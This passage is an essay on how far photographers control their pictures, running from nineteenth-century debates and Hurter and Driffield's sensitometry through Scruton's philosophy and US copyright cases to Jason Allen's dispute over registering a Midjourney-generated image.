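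In 1862 Ingres, then in his eighties and the most honoured painter in France, signed a protest with Hippolyte Flandrin, Puvis de Chavannes and other artists against any treatment of photography as art. They described photography as a series of entirely manual operations, which took some practice but could never produce anything comparable to the fruits of intelligence and artistic study. Thomas's complaint was almost the reverse. He accepted that the photographer used his mind before the exposure, but objected that his hand then had nothing to do. The painters also had a trade to protect, since a sitter who could buy a photograph had less need of a painted portrait. Neither they nor Baudelaire offered evidence about what a photographer can and cannot change.

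### Emerson's recantation

The physician Peter Henry Emerson gave up medicine to photograph the fields and waterways of East Anglia. His 1889 handbook, *Naturalistic Photography for Students of the Art*, argued that a photographer could make art without imitating paintings. He told readers to focus sharply on the main object and leave the rest slightly soft, because he thought the eye saw a scene this way. He also cared about tone, meaning how light or dark each part of a picture is relative to the others. He believed a photographer with a trained eye could adjust these relations during development until they were true to nature. He despised retouching, which he thought turned a photograph into a bad drawing.

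A year later he took it back in a pamphlet with a black mourning border, *The Death of Naturalistic Photography*. He now called photography a very limited art because it left almost no room for the photographer's individuality. He still allowed some control through focusing, exposure (though this was "working in the dark") and the choice of printing method, but he no longer believed that anyone could alter tones at will in development. His reasons for changing his mind included conversations with a great artist, whom historians usually take to be Whistler, and an exhibition of Hokusai's prints. The reason that bears on control was an 1890 paper by Ferdinand Hurter and Vero Charles Driffield, two scientists working in the chemical industry in Lancashire.

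Hurter and Driffield wanted to replace guesswork about exposure with measurement. They exposed strips of a plate to a standard candle, each for longer than the last, then developed the plate and measured how much light each strip let through. The opacity of a strip is the light falling on it divided by the light that gets through, so a strip that passes a quarter of the light has an opacity of 4. They defined density as the logarithm of opacity and found it proportional to the silver deposited on the strip.

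When they plotted density against the logarithm of the exposure, they got an S-shaped curve. At very low and very high exposures, extra light added little density. In between, the curve was close to a straight line:

D = γ × log(E / i)

D is the density and E is the exposure, which is the brightness of the light multiplied by the time. The constant i depends on the plate's sensitivity, and γ (gamma) is the steepness of the line, which increases with development time.

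Suppose three parts of a scene, a dark coat, a grey wall and a white cloth, give the plate exposures of 4, 16 and 64 times i. If the photographer stops development when γ is 0.5, the three densities are about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. If he continues until γ is 1, they are about 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8. Both sets are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, because γ multiplies every density by the same amount. According to Hurter and Driffield, ordinary development cannot change those ratios once the shutter has closed.

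This rule threatened a good deal of studio craft. Operators had long adjusted the developer to bring up the shadows or hold back the highlights. Many were skilled and attentive, and sincerely believed they were correcting the relations between tones. If Hurter and Driffield were right, these operators were mostly changing how fast all the densities rose together. Later chemists found that the rule is only approximate and that adding bromide to the developer disturbs it, but it was accurate enough to refute the claim that a photographer could reset each tone by judgement.

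Emerson was wrong to infer that photographers had little control over tonal relations. Printing paper responds to the light coming through the negative, so the tones in the print depend on the ratio of opacities, not the ratio of densities. In the example, the lightly developed negative has opacities of 2, 4 and 8, and the fully developed one has 4, 16 and 64. The ratio between the coat and the cloth is therefore four to one in the first and sixteen to one in the second. On the same paper, the first would make a soft, grey picture and the second a harsh one. The photographer can get any result between them by choosing when to stop development.

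The photographer can also choose the exposure. If it is long enough, all three parts of the scene fall on the straight section of the curve. If it is shorter, the coat falls on the flat section at the bottom and loses its folds. The photographer can also change the light on the scene beforehand, as studios did with their blinds, and this does alter one tone without the others. Emerson mostly worked outdoors, in places like the Norfolk marshes, where he could not use blinds, but he could come back in different weather.

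He was also too pessimistic about how true to nature a photograph could be. When γ is 1, the opacities in the example match the exposures exactly, so the negative accurately records the relative brightness of the scene. Hurter and Driffield called such a negative theoretically perfect and thought it attainable if the scene's range of brightness was not too great. A paper print can't show as wide a range as many outdoor scenes contain, but painters' pigments have the same limitation.

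Emerson was right that exposure and development act on the whole plate at once. A painter can darken a wall in a picture without darkening a coat. A photographer who wants the same effect after the exposure has to work by hand, for example by shading part of the print or painting on the negative, and Emerson did not regard these methods as pure photography. His conclusion therefore depends on both Hurter and Driffield's measurements and his own rule against handwork.

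The measurements could just as well have encouraged Emerson, because a person can plan for a process that follows a known law. Around 1940 the American photographers Ansel Adams and Fred Archer turned these curves into a teaching method, the Zone System. The photographer measures the brightness of several parts of the scene, sets the exposure to keep the desired detail in the shadows, and then chooses the development that will make the highlights as bright as desired. Emerson had called exposure working in the dark, but Adams's students learned to predict the result before they opened the shutter. They still could not change one tone independently of all the others, but they could choose the compromise in advance.

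### Brushwork, waiting and choosing

Other photographers did not object to handwork. Farley describes how Oscar Rejlander assembled *The Two Ways of Life*, a large allegory shown in 1857, from about thirty negatives of figures and several more of the background. Henry Peach Robinson used five negatives to make *Fading Away* (1858), a scene of a dying girl and her family. He sketched the whole composition and planned the joins before choosing his models and costumes. By the end of the century the pictorialists, who wanted photographs to rank with paintings, were printing on textured paper, softening outlines and working over negatives and prints by hand. Gertrude Käsebier treated hers with sprays and washes, and Frank Eugene scratched lines into the plate.

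Critics called this faking. Edward Steichen, then a young painter and photographer who made such prints himself, answered them in "Ye Fakers", published in the first issue of the magazine *Camera Work* in 1903. He conceded that a print worked over by hand might not be a pure photograph. But he thought the faking started much earlier, when the photographer regulates the exposure or mixes the developer to raise or lower the contrast. "Every photograph is a fake from start to finish," he wrote, and the differences were a matter of degree and ability.

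Steichen therefore credited the photographer's choices at every stage. He was right that no photograph comes about without choices, but by placing them all on a continuum he obscured the difference that had troubled Emerson. Mixing a developer for contrast changes the whole plate by one rule, while a brush can change a single patch of a print, which gives finer control than anything done in the developing dish. A photographer who wants to lighten only one face in a crowd can't do it by timing the exposure, even though the timing influences the picture.

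In "A Plea for Straight Photography" (1904), the critic Sadakichi Hartmann objected to the trend of heavily reworking photographs by hand. He was responding to a Pittsburgh exhibition by the Photo-Secession, the group around the photographer Alfred Stieglitz. He wanted photographers to rely on the camera, their eye and their knowledge of composition, wait for the scene to reach its best moment, and compose so well that the negative needed little or no alteration. He accepted some retouching and shading but rejected brush marks, finger daubs and scratches because he considered them foreign to the medium.

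Hartmann's ideal photographer was Stieglitz at his best. In a description that Farley quotes, Stieglitz lets his models pose themselves. He thinks the picture out completely, studies the light and the position of the figures, waits for the right conditions, and then waits for the figures to fall into place without knowing it. He arranges nothing in front of the camera, so he would get almost no credit under Sarony's list of acts. Hartmann credited him for the thinking and waiting he did up to the exposure. Stieglitz also wanted credit for the work that came afterward. In an 1899 passage that Rosson quotes, he complained of the common view that the steps after developing the plate needed "little or no thought".

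In effect, Hartmann's rule forbids marks that people can see and tolerates many that they can't. *Sans retouche* (2008), an article in the journal Études photographiques, describes a test in which heavy retouching in greasy pencil on a glass negative was impossible to detect in the print, or even by looking at the back of the plate. Historical collections seldom keep a negative with its print, so old pictures are hard to check this way. The article observes that good retouching is by definition invisible. A print with no visible handwork may therefore owe more to a retoucher than one of Steichen's does, though a viewer judging by the surface would conclude the opposite.

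Sixty years later, John Szarkowski, the curator of photography at the Museum of Modern Art, developed Hartmann's idea of the photographer as a patient observer into a general theory. In *The Photographer's Eye* (1966), he wrote that paintings were made but photographs were taken, and that the photographer's problem was choosing what to include in the frame, from which position and at what moment. He later called photography "a system of visual editing". In the passage that Farley uses as an epigraph, Szarkowski says that photography, like chess or writing, is a matter of choosing among given possibilities, except that in photography the possibilities are infinite.

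Szarkowski's argument answers Emerson's complaint without disputing his chemistry. Emerson found that he couldn't adjust the parts of a picture one by one, as he wanted to, but Szarkowski's photographer chooses between whole pictures. If the wall is too dark from where she stands, she can move, wait for a cloud or photograph something else. Her control is still limited, because she can consider only a few of the infinite possibilities and has to choose before she knows exactly what the plate will record.

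### Scruton's argument

The British philosopher Roger Scruton gave the case against the photographer its most careful form in "Photography and Representation", which appeared in the journal *Critical Inquiry* in 1981. He contrasted an ideal painting with an ideal photograph. By "ideal" he did not mean the best of its kind. An ideal photograph is one that comes about entirely by the photographic process, with no painting or drawing mixed in. The argument runs roughly as follows:

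1. A picture is a representation, in Scruton's sense, only if it expresses a thought about its subject and viewers can find that thought in how the picture looks.
2. A picture can express such a thought only if its appearance, including its details, depends on what its maker intended.
3. An ideal photograph is the effect of a causal process that starts from its subject.
4. In that process, the details of the picture depend on how the subject looked, whatever the photographer believed or intended.
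5. An ideal photograph therefore cannot express a thought about its subject.
6. It is therefore not a representation, and to take an interest in it is to take an interest in the thing it shows.

A painter can paint a man who never existed, or give a real man a cruelty that nobody else has seen in him. A photograph of a man requires that he existed and looked more or less as he does in the picture. Scruton compared taking a photograph to pointing at something, which is deliberate and can be done well or badly, but does not describe the thing pointed at.

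Scruton knew that photographers pose their subjects, but he did not think this undermined his argument. If a photographer dresses a model as Venus, the model and the costume represent Venus, and the camera records that representation. On this view, Sarony's work with Wilde was closer to directing a play, and the photograph is a record of the performance. Scruton also thought that even a photographer who arranges every fold of a dress has few ways to show that the folds are intentional, because an accidental fold would look the same. This also applies to the portrait of Wilde.

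Scruton accepted that real photographers often interfere with the process, but he said that to that extent they had become painters. Emerson had likewise counted handwork as impure. Both excluded the means by which photographers control single details and then concluded that photography offered no such control. Scruton could defend his definition of photography by saying that he wanted to know what it contributes by itself. But then his conclusion is about the process, and how far it applies to photographers remains open, because they rarely leave the process alone.

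Dawn Wilson attacked the third and fourth premises in a 2009 reply, published under the name Dawn Phillips in the *British Journal of Aesthetics*. She argued that Scruton had confused a photograph with what she called the photographic event, in which light from the subject affects a sensitive surface. That event is causal, and every photograph requires one, but it doesn't produce a visible picture until somebody develops the plate. The print's appearance also depends on developing and printing, and people can do both with intentions about how the subject should look.

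Wilson's reply convincingly rebuts the idea that the subject alone determines the picture, but it leaves open how much the photographer determines. Hurter and Driffield's curve describes one of the later steps in making the picture, where the photographer can choose the overall contrast but can't adjust each detail independently. If a camera develops its own pictures, its manufacturer has already settled most of these later steps. An engineer's intentions then still affect how the picture looks, but the engineer has never seen the subject.

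In a 2003 reply in the journal *Mind*, Dominic Lopes granted, for the sake of argument, that people who look at a photograph see the subject through it, but he denied that this made the photograph no more interesting than the subject. A photograph shows a thing motionless, cut off from its surroundings, and to viewers who may be far away or not yet born when it was taken, so looking at the picture is a different experience from standing in front of the thing. This defeats the last step of the argument without relying on control. It doesn't show that the photographer was responsible for the difference, since a camera set off by accident would also freeze and frame its subject.

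In *Four Arts of Photography* (2016), Lopes criticized Scruton's argument premise by premise. He thought that no single refutation was right for all photographs, because the argument fails at different points for different kinds of photographic art. One kind fits Wilson's account, and in it, work done on an image after the exposure counts as photography rather than painting, as Steichen would have agreed. Other kinds express something by relying on the fact that a camera records a scene regardless of what the photographer believes. For example, a photographer who wants to show that a street is empty benefits from using a device that would have recorded a passer-by.

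The second premise matters most for the question of control. Read literally, it requires a maker to intend every detail, which painters don't do either. Watercolour dries in patterns and bristles leave marks that the painter didn't plan. A defender of Scruton could answer that the painter can paint over any of these marks, and so has accepted the ones that remain. This version of the demand is fairer, because the maker only has to be able to veto each detail, not plan it. Photographers who avoid handwork can veto only the whole picture. If the face is perfect but the hand has moved, they must keep both or discard both.

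Even the fairer version of the objection sets too high a standard. Stieglitz waited until the figures stood where he wanted them. He did not choose the number of cobblestones, but six more would not have changed the thought his picture expressed. His control depends on whether he could have got a different picture in the respects he cared about, and whether he would have rejected one that failed in those respects. Requiring control of every detail would also disqualify film directors, architects and anyone else who supervises more work than one person can do by hand. An attentive supervisor would fail that test just as surely as one who had left the room.

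Some details of a photograph lie outside the photographer's control. Talbot remarked in *The Pencil of Nature* in the 1840s that a photographer often discovers, perhaps long afterwards, that he has depicted things he had not noticed at the time. Sometimes a distant clock face in a view of a building records the hour. A photographer who saw the clock in the print and kept it had at least accepted it, but if he sold the print without noticing, the clock was there only because it had been in front of the lens.

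## Photographs that nobody posed

Justice Miller credited Sarony with the arrangement and declined to say what should happen when a photographer had arranged nothing. American judges soon faced such pictures. They had only Sarony's list to work from, so over the next century they expanded it until almost any use of a camera could satisfy it.

### The child's finger

Benjamin Falk, the New York portraitist who had photographed Julia Marlowe, brought many of the early cases. Farley counts at least ten reported decisions under his name. In *Falk v. Brett Lithographing Co.* (1891), a federal circuit court in New York considered his photograph of a woman named Josie Sadler and her child. Falk had posed them to his liking when the child, unprompted, put a finger in her mouth. He thought this improved the picture and took the photograph. A lithographing company reversed the image, changed small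 details and used it for advertising. It argued that Falk had not done enough to be the author.

Judge Wheeler conceded that Falk had done less to prepare his subjects than Sarony had. He still decided for Falk, who had placed the sitters and used the child's gesture "at the proper time". This moved part of the authorship from arranging the scene to choosing when to take the photograph. Falk did not cause the gesture, but he noticed it, liked it and acted on it. He would presumably have waited if the gesture had not suited the picture.

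Wheeler also reasoned that other people might photograph the same pair in nearly the same positions, but no other picture would be exactly like this one, so nobody else could be its author. This argument is much weaker, because it would work equally well if Falk had pressed the shutter release by accident. Later judges still relied heavily on it.

Falk lost a case in 1897 over a picture of the dancer Loie Fuller because he told a federal court in Louisiana only that he was the author and did not describe his work. The judge thought that writing a book or carving a statue always took intellectual effort but that producing a photograph might not, so a photographer had to prove the effort. Farley thinks the judge read Miller correctly. Falk had won another case after describing his curtains, screens and lights at length, and he could probably have given a similar description here.

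Sarony's list was little help with a picture of a building. In 1905 a federal judge in New Jersey doubted that copyright covered a purely mechanical record of a building's outlines. But in *Pagano v. Charles Beseler Co.* (1916), a New York court protected a photograph of a street scene outside the New York Public Library because the photographer had judged when to take it. The court thought he had caught the pedestrians and a traffic policeman in artistic positions. He could not have told the policeman where to stand, but his timing affected where everyone appeared in the picture.

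Two years later, a Connecticut court again relied on the pose. It credited a photographer with grouping and arranging about five hundred pupils on the front steps of New Haven High School. Farley calls this administrative posing. The photographer seems to have had little choice in how to arrange so many pupils there.

### From circus posters to every photograph

In *Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing Co.* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled that copyright covered three colour lithographs advertising a circus. Holmes reasoned that even a picture copied from life is one individual's personal reaction to nature, and that personality always contains something unique. This describes the posters fairly, since somebody drew them. It fits photographs less well, because light supplies most of the details no matter who opens the lens.

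In *Jewelers' Circular Pub. Co. v. Keystone Pub. Co.*, the trial judge Learned Hand (1921) applied Holmes's reasoning to photographs. The publisher of a directory of jewellers' trade marks had sued a rival for copying its illustrations. A draughtswoman had drawn some of the marks freehand. The trade-mark owners had supplied others as finished illustrations, which the publisher could transfer to printing blocks by photography. Hand thought these were protected too. He reasoned that even the simplest photograph shows "the personal influence of the author", and that no two photographs are exactly the same.

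Hand did not identify any personal influence in the illustrations before him, though lawyers often quote this remark as if he had studied how photographers work. Somebody who photographs a printed trade mark can affect the result, for instance by getting it crooked, but in a directory that is a fault. Hand also considered the question irrelevant, because the Copyright Act of 1909 protected photographs regardless of how much personality went into them.

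That second argument no longer works. *Copyright and the Myth of Creativity* (Szynol, 2025) explains that the Supreme Court ruled in *Feist* (1991) that the Constitution itself requires originality, including at least a "modicum of creativity". Congress cannot waive this requirement for photographs. Anyone defending Hand's conclusion must therefore rely more on his remark about personal influence than he did.

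### Zapruder's choices

On 22 November 1963 Abraham Zapruder, a dress manufacturer in Dallas, set out to film President Kennedy passing by. According to Wyatt (1968), in *Time Inc. v. Bernard Geis Associates*, Zapruder first thought of filming from his office, then went down to the street for a better view. He tried several places and settled on a concrete pedestal about four feet high, from which he could see the President's car turn the corner and come towards him. He felt unsteady when he tested the camera, so his receptionist climbed up to steady him. He filmed about 480 frames, of which 40 are relevant to the shots that hit the car.

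*Life* magazine bought the film three days later for $150,000. When the philosopher Josiah Thompson published a book on the assassination containing "sketches" that were copies of frames, the magazine's owner sued his publishers. The publishers argued that the film was not original, but Judge Wyatt disagreed. *Copyright and the JFK Assassination*, on the legal site internetcases, quotes his list of Zapruder's choices: the kind of camera (movies rather than snapshots), the film (colour), the lens (telephoto), the area, the time, and the spot where he stood.

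Most of these choices had little to do with what the film shows. Zapruder would have used the same camera, film and lens at a birthday party. The President's route and timetable largely settled the area and the time. The spot was the only choice Zapruder made specifically for this film that affected every frame. He chose it to get a good view of the motorcade, but nobody would have paid $150,000 for a film that showed only a motorcade.

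Farley objects that the court described happenstance as creative direction. Wyatt himself wrote that Zapruder was there "by sheer happenstance". That is a little unfair to Zapruder, who had planned to film the President and gone to some trouble to do it. If he had stayed in his office or stood behind a taller spectator, the record of the shooting would have been worse or missing. He therefore controlled the view but not the event that made the film famous. Wyatt's list does not make this distinction.

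The list also doesn't distinguish Zapruder from anyone else with a camera. Every photographer uses some camera and lens, stands somewhere and starts at some time, so anyone who takes a picture passes this test.

The publishers still won, because Wyatt held that their copying was fair use, which the law permits without the owner's consent. He reasoned that the public had an interest in the fullest information about the assassination and that the book did not compete with the film. He could therefore apply a lenient standard of originality without giving *Life* control over the evidence.

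### Three kinds of originality, and three stages

Several later courts repeated lists like Wyatt's. Kaplan (2005), in *Mannion v. Coors Brewing Company*, objected to these lists for confusing a photographer's decisions with the originality of the picture. He argued that choosing a lens does not make a picture original, though the effect of that lens might.

Kaplan distinguished three ways in which a photograph can be original. Rendition is how the picture shows its subject, including the angle, light, exposure and developing. Timing means being in the right place at the right moment. Creation of the subject means arranging the scene, as Sarony did. The distinction affects what the photographer can forbid. A photographer who caught a salmon apparently leaping into a bear's mouth owns that image, but others may go to the same river and try for the same moment. A photographer who posed a couple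 on a bench with eight puppies on their laps can often stop others from recreating the scene.

The case concerned a portrait of the basketball player Kevin Garnett, shot from below against a cloudy sky. A beer advertisement had imitated it with another model. The advertisers said Garnett had chosen his own clothes, jewellery and pose, much as Falk's opponents had said of Julia Marlowe. Kaplan replied that the photographer, Jonathan Mannion, had told Garnett to dress plainly, wear as much jewellery as possible and look "chilled out". He had orchestrated the scene, even if he had not planned every detail, and had then decided to capture it. Kaplan left a jury to decide whether the advertisement was too similar.

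These categories fit the earlier cases well. Falk created part of his subject by placing Sadler and her child, and the finger was a matter of timing. Zapruder has some claim to rendition because of his viewpoint. But "timing" covers both Stieglitz, who waited for figures to fall into place, and a passer-by who happened to be looking the right way. Kaplan also judged rendition by the finished work and considered it irrelevant that Mannion had not described his film, camera and filters. This makes sense when a court is comparing two pictures, but a finished picture seldom shows which features somebody intended.

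The European Union's Court of Justice instead divided the photographer's work into stages. *Painer* (2011) concerned portraits that Eva-Maria Painer, a freelance photographer, had taken of Natascha Kampusch, an Austrian schoolgirl who was later kidnapped. When Kampusch escaped in 2006, newspapers had no recent picture of her and printed Painer's portraits without permission. The court held that copyright protects a portrait if it is the author's own intellectual creation and reflects her personality through "free and creative choices". Before the exposure, a photographer can choose the background, pose and lighting. During it, she can choose the framing, angle and atmosphere. Afterwards, she can choose among developing techniques or use software.

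The European judges gave credit for the later work that Miller had passed over. But they only listed the choices a portrait photographer can make, and left the Austrian court to decide whether Painer had made them. A nursery photographer who uses the same backdrop and lights for every child has the same choices available as Sarony did, but may make none of them.

### Passing without much thought

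In practice American courts seldom look closely at this. Kaiser, Song and Frankel (2025), in *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, collect recent cases in which the threshold was very low, and Szynol describes two more, about council meetings and a Netflix series:

| Case | What the person did | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|
| Roe (2015) | Left a phone recording in her purse while a man harassed her | Barely enough for the claim to continue, because she said she had judged what the phone would pick up |
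| Inglewood (2015) | Made straightforward recordings of city council meetings | Enough, but with very narrow protection |
| Otto (2018) | Photographed Donald Trump when he walked in on a wedding | Nobody disputed originality |
| Pohl (2019) | Took before-and-after pictures of a dental patient in five minutes | An appeal court reversed a ruling that they had no creativity |
| Cruz (2020) | Photographed an arrest on the street with an iPhone | Enough, because he recognised the moment and chose to take the picture |
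| Whyte Monkee (2022) | Put a video camera on a tripod and left it running | The trial court found some originality in the angle, lighting and framing |

The appeal court in the dental case credited Dr Pohl with choosing a type of camera, moving in close, and asking the patient to look at the camera and smile. Kaplan had explained fourteen years earlier why choosing a type of camera was not enough. Kaiser and colleagues question whether anyone advertising dental work would have done otherwise, and whether leaving the lights on should also have earned him credit.

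To show how far this has gone, Kaiser and colleagues imagine Sarony sitting down to rest in the chair where he has been photographing Wilde. Wilde wanders over to the camera, which Sarony has already set up, and takes a picture without thinking. Modern courts would almost certainly call Wilde the author, although he chose only to release the shutter. Kaiser and colleagues compare him to someone whose act helped cause an accident but was too loosely connected to it to make him legally responsible. Brett drew a similar line in 1883 when he looked for the effective cause of the cricketers' photograph.

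They propose asking whether a choice foreseeably led to something expressive in the picture. A photographer who crouches by a river for days to catch a fish jumping passes this test, but someone who happens to press the button as a fish jumps does not. On this view, Falk deserves credit for the finger in the mouth, since he saw it before he acted. Zapruder would get credit for the clear view of Elm Street but not for the shooting.

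This is a better test of control than Wyatt's list, though it may be too strict for people like Cruz. He could not foresee the arrest when he went out for a walk, but he saw it before he raised his phone and could roughly foresee the picture he would get, so his contribution, though small, was not pure luck. Proof is the harder problem, because photographers can easily claim afterwards that they foresaw whatever came out well.

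In *Sands v. CBS Interactive* (2019), the photographer who sued could not confidently tell his pictures from those another photographer had taken of the same subject that day. The court still found his pictures original. A difference that the photographer himself can't recognise is poor evidence of his personal influence, even if Hand was probably right that no two photographs are absolutely alike.

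### Effort without choice

A few photographs still failed to qualify for copyright. The Bridgeman Art Library, which supplied publishers with museums' photographs of old paintings to reproduce, sued the software company Corel for copying them. The paintings were out of copyright, so Bridgeman needed a separate copyright in the photographs. Farley quotes a hearing at which Bridgeman's lawyer described how the photographer judges the tones coming off the painting and chooses the film and the light. Judge Kaplan asked whether the developers of the Xerox machine hadn't also had to consider the tones coming off the paper. He told the lawyer that almost all photography was original, but "you may have found the exception".

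Kaplan ruled against Bridgeman in 1999, six years before the Mannion case. He accepted that making an exact copy could take a great deal of skill, but held that skill alone did not make the copy original. He also worried that if every faithful photograph of a painting earned a new copyright, a museum that controlled access to the painting could keep controlling its image long after the painter's rights had expired.

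Farley likens this ruling to the argument of the lithographers who called Sarony a mere operator. She thinks Bridgeman had made a strong argument that even functional photographs involve many choices. They do, but the painting determined in advance what each choice should achieve, so two photographers who both did the job perfectly would produce the same picture. The ruling is much harder to reconcile with Hand's, since the photographs in his case were also meant to be exact copies of flat pictures.

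*Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008) raised the same issue in a case involving much more labour. Toyota's advertisers wanted digital models of its cars, and the work went to Meshwerks, a small company. Its staff taped a grid onto each car and used a jointed arm connected to a computer to measure the points where the lines crossed. Software joined the points into a wire frame that was too crude to use, so staff corrected it by hand on screen. They used photographs to build parts that the arm could not measure well, such as headlights and door handles. According to Meshwerks, about 90 per cent of the data points in the finished models came from this handwork, and each car took 80 to 100 hours.

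Meshwerks sued Toyota for using the models in more advertisements than Meshwerks said it had agreed to, and lost. Judge Neil Gorsuch, who later joined the Supreme Court, accepted that the models took skill to make but found nothing original in them. Meshwerks had set out to reproduce the cars exactly and had succeeded. Toyota's designers had decided on the shapes, and other people added the lighting, colour and background later.

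By then the Supreme Court had settled in *Feist* that labour alone does not earn a copyright. It refused to protect a telephone company's alphabetical listings, however much work had gone into compiling them. Kaplan likewise wrote in *Mannion* that protection comes from the features of the work rather than the effort behind it.

Labour does not prove control either, although the copyists at Meshwerks had plenty of both. When a fender looked wrong, they could see it and move it. They got no copyright for this, because every correction brought the model closer to a car that somebody else had designed. A person can therefore have excellent control over whether a result meets a fixed standard and still fail copyright's test. The evidence of that control is that somebody compared the model with the car and changed it where they differed. A firm could spend a hundred hours on a model without comparing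 it properly, and a good inspector might find the one serious mistake in ten minutes.

### The monkey and the photographer

In 2011 a crested macaque in a reserve on Sulawesi, Indonesia, pressed the shutter of a camera belonging to David Slater, a British wildlife photographer. One of the pictures, a grinning self-portrait, became famous, and Slater published it in a book. The animal-rights group PETA sued him on behalf of a macaque it identified as Naruto, claiming that Naruto was the author and that Slater had infringed his copyright.

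In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), a federal appeals court in California decided only whether the monkey could sue. Bound by an earlier ruling about whales and dolphins, the judges accepted that an animal might meet the Constitution's requirements for bringing a case. But the Copyright Act does not expressly allow animals to sue, so they dismissed the claim. They never decided who the author was, although Kaiser and colleagues cite the case as one in which the requirement of a human author defeated the monkey's copyright.

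They also did not decide whether Slater was the author. He had not asked them to, and the claim failed before the court heard evidence about his work. The US Copyright Office had announced in 2014 that it would not register a photograph taken by a monkey, but this does not settle how much preparation would make such a photograph a person's work. Slater said he had spent days with the troop, put the camera on a tripod, fitted a wide-angle lens and adjusted the settings for close-ups of faces, hoping that the animals would come and look. PETA said he had left the camera unattended and Naruto had used it.

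If Slater's account is right, he has a better claim than Wilde in the story about the resting photographer. He chose the camera, the lens and the place, which is much of what Wyatt credited to Zapruder, and he foresaw roughly the kind of picture he might get. The macaque supplied the pose, the expression and the moment. Sarony had also left the moment to Richardson, so who releases the shutter cannot be decisive, but Sarony could tell Richardson to wait, while Slater could only choose afterwards among the pictures the macaque had taken. If the macaque instead picked up a camera that Slater had left lying around, choosing among the pictures was almost all Slater contributed.

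### Why judges keep the threshold low

Holmes gave the best-known reason in the circus case. He thought it dangerous for people trained only in the law to judge the worth of pictures. They would miss some works of genius, which can seem repulsive until the public learns to understand them, and would deny protection to pictures that appealed to less educated people. The French rulings of the 1860s had already shown how inconsistent such judgements could be.

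The drafters of the Copyright Act of 1976 were also cautious. Szynol reports that an earlier proposal required "original creative authorship", and that they dropped "creative" for fear that courts would demand more than before. He concludes that copyright protects content that someone has generated independently, and has never really required creativity. This explains better than the judges' own language why the tripod video is protected and the photographs of paintings, which are copies, are not.

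Szynol objects that the low threshold lets people own ordinary speech and raw footage that others should be free to use. In one case, a court found that refugees' answers to factual questions, given in interviews for a film script, were probably creative enough for copyright. Courts reduce the problem by treating some copyrights as "thin", meaning valid but narrow. For example, a photographer had a valid copyright in his picture of a blue vodka bottle but lost to a competitor who had made nearly the same picture, because there are only so many ways to photograph a bottle for an advertisement. But Kaiser and colleagues point out that leaving such questions until late in a lawsuit makes it expensive, so defendants may settle a weak claim rather than pay to contest it.

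Courts have also applied Holmes's argument more broadly than it justifies. He objected to judges deciding whether a picture was good. They can ask which of its features depended on the photographer without judging its quality, as the judge in the Louisiana case tried to do when Falk gave him no facts to work with. Kaiser and colleagues propose that photographers name their creative choices at the start of a lawsuit, so that the other side can test those claims against the evidence. The wedding guest who photographed Trump may have made several such choices, but he never had to name them.

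## An image chosen after 624 prompts

Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney, a program that produces images from a written description, or prompt. The picture won first place in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, and Allen applied to register the copyright that September. According to McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*, the US Copyright Office refused in December and upheld its refusal twice in 2023. Allen sued in September 2024, and a federal court in Colorado now has to decide whether writing prompts can make someone the author of an image.

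*Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2026) describes how Allen made the image. He entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney produced a grid of four images for each prompt, so he may have seen about 2,500. He could also pick an image he liked and ask for variations, four new images similar to it in style and composition. After choosing one image, he fixed flaws and adjusted details in Photoshop, then enlarged it with two other tools. The whole process took more than a hundred hours, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

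Allen's account of the prompts became more specific. In 2022 he told the Office only what kinds of thing they covered, such as subject, tone, colours, composition and era. In his later complaint to the court, summarised in *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025), he said he had asked for women in Victorian dresses performing opera, a space helmet on each performer, a stage, an audience and a window onto the world outside. He never gave the Office the prompts themselves, because he thought that would be like explaining a magic trick. Withholding them may hurt his case, since the court is supposed to judge the refusal on the evidence the Office had.

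The Office did not object to Allen's use of AI and was willing to consider registering his own changes if he stated on the form that he was not claiming the image Midjourney had generated. He wanted to register the whole picture, so the dispute is about the image as it was before he edited it in Photoshop.

### Allen's argument from Sarony

In August 2025 Allen asked the court to decide the case without a trial. He relied on the Supreme Court's ruling for Napoleon Sarony, who had posed Oscar Wilde and left the camera to an assistant. Allen argued that the Court had looked for creative choices behind the machine's output and had not counted the use of a machine against the photographer. He said that he too had chosen a subject, a mood and a style, and had kept going until the picture matched what he had in mind. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work*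 (2025) reports his complaint that the Office was trying to "police a creator's methods". He added that the law had long protected lucky accidents, and that no court had ever rejected a photographer's claim for lack of control over the result.

He is nearly right about the photographers. A court that finds some originality in footage from a video camera left running on a tripod requires little control, and Allen certainly put more thought into his picture than that took. But this argument only supports equal treatment. If courts have been too generous to people with cameras, Allen may deserve the same generosity, though it wouldn't follow that he controlled what Midjourney drew.

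The comparison with Sarony is weaker as evidence of control. Sarony had Wilde in front of him and could have him move a misplaced foot before taking the photograph. Allen could not see or adjust a scene before Midjourney made the picture. He was more like a customer who writes to a distant studio asking for a poet in velvet under soft light and receives four prints by post.

Allen also cited Farley's research to show that Sarony had relied on assistants. The Office replied that the Supreme Court had never considered what the assistants did. That is true, but a better answer is that the assistants differed from Midjourney because Sarony was in the room with Richardson and could correct him halfway through.

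### The comparison with a commissioned artist

The Office answered in January 2026 that prompts work like instructions to a commissioned artist. A collector may tell a painter what she wants, look at several attempts and accept one, but nobody calls her the author of the painting. The Office said Allen likewise supplied ideas and approved a result, while Midjourney turned the ideas into a particular picture.

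American courts have often had to distinguish the person who wants something made from the person who makes it. In one case that the Office cites, a woman told programmers what tasks her company's software should perform and how it should sort data. In another, a builder gave a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings, but the draughtsman had to work out most of the house himself. Neither the woman nor the builder was an author. But a man who assembled a set of maps and directed a printing firm in detail as it combined them could be the author of the result, because the printers did not alter the substance of what he gave them.

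To show that Midjourney was more like the draughtsman than the printers, the Office pointed to examples of its output. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" had produced twelve images of a green ceramic pitcher shaped like an owl, but the form, the shade of green and the eyes varied. Another user had asked for a happy white bunny with low ears and received several images with high ears, one with an ear missing, and at least one in which the bunny looked unhappy. According to Midjourney's instructions, a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce an image with a cake.

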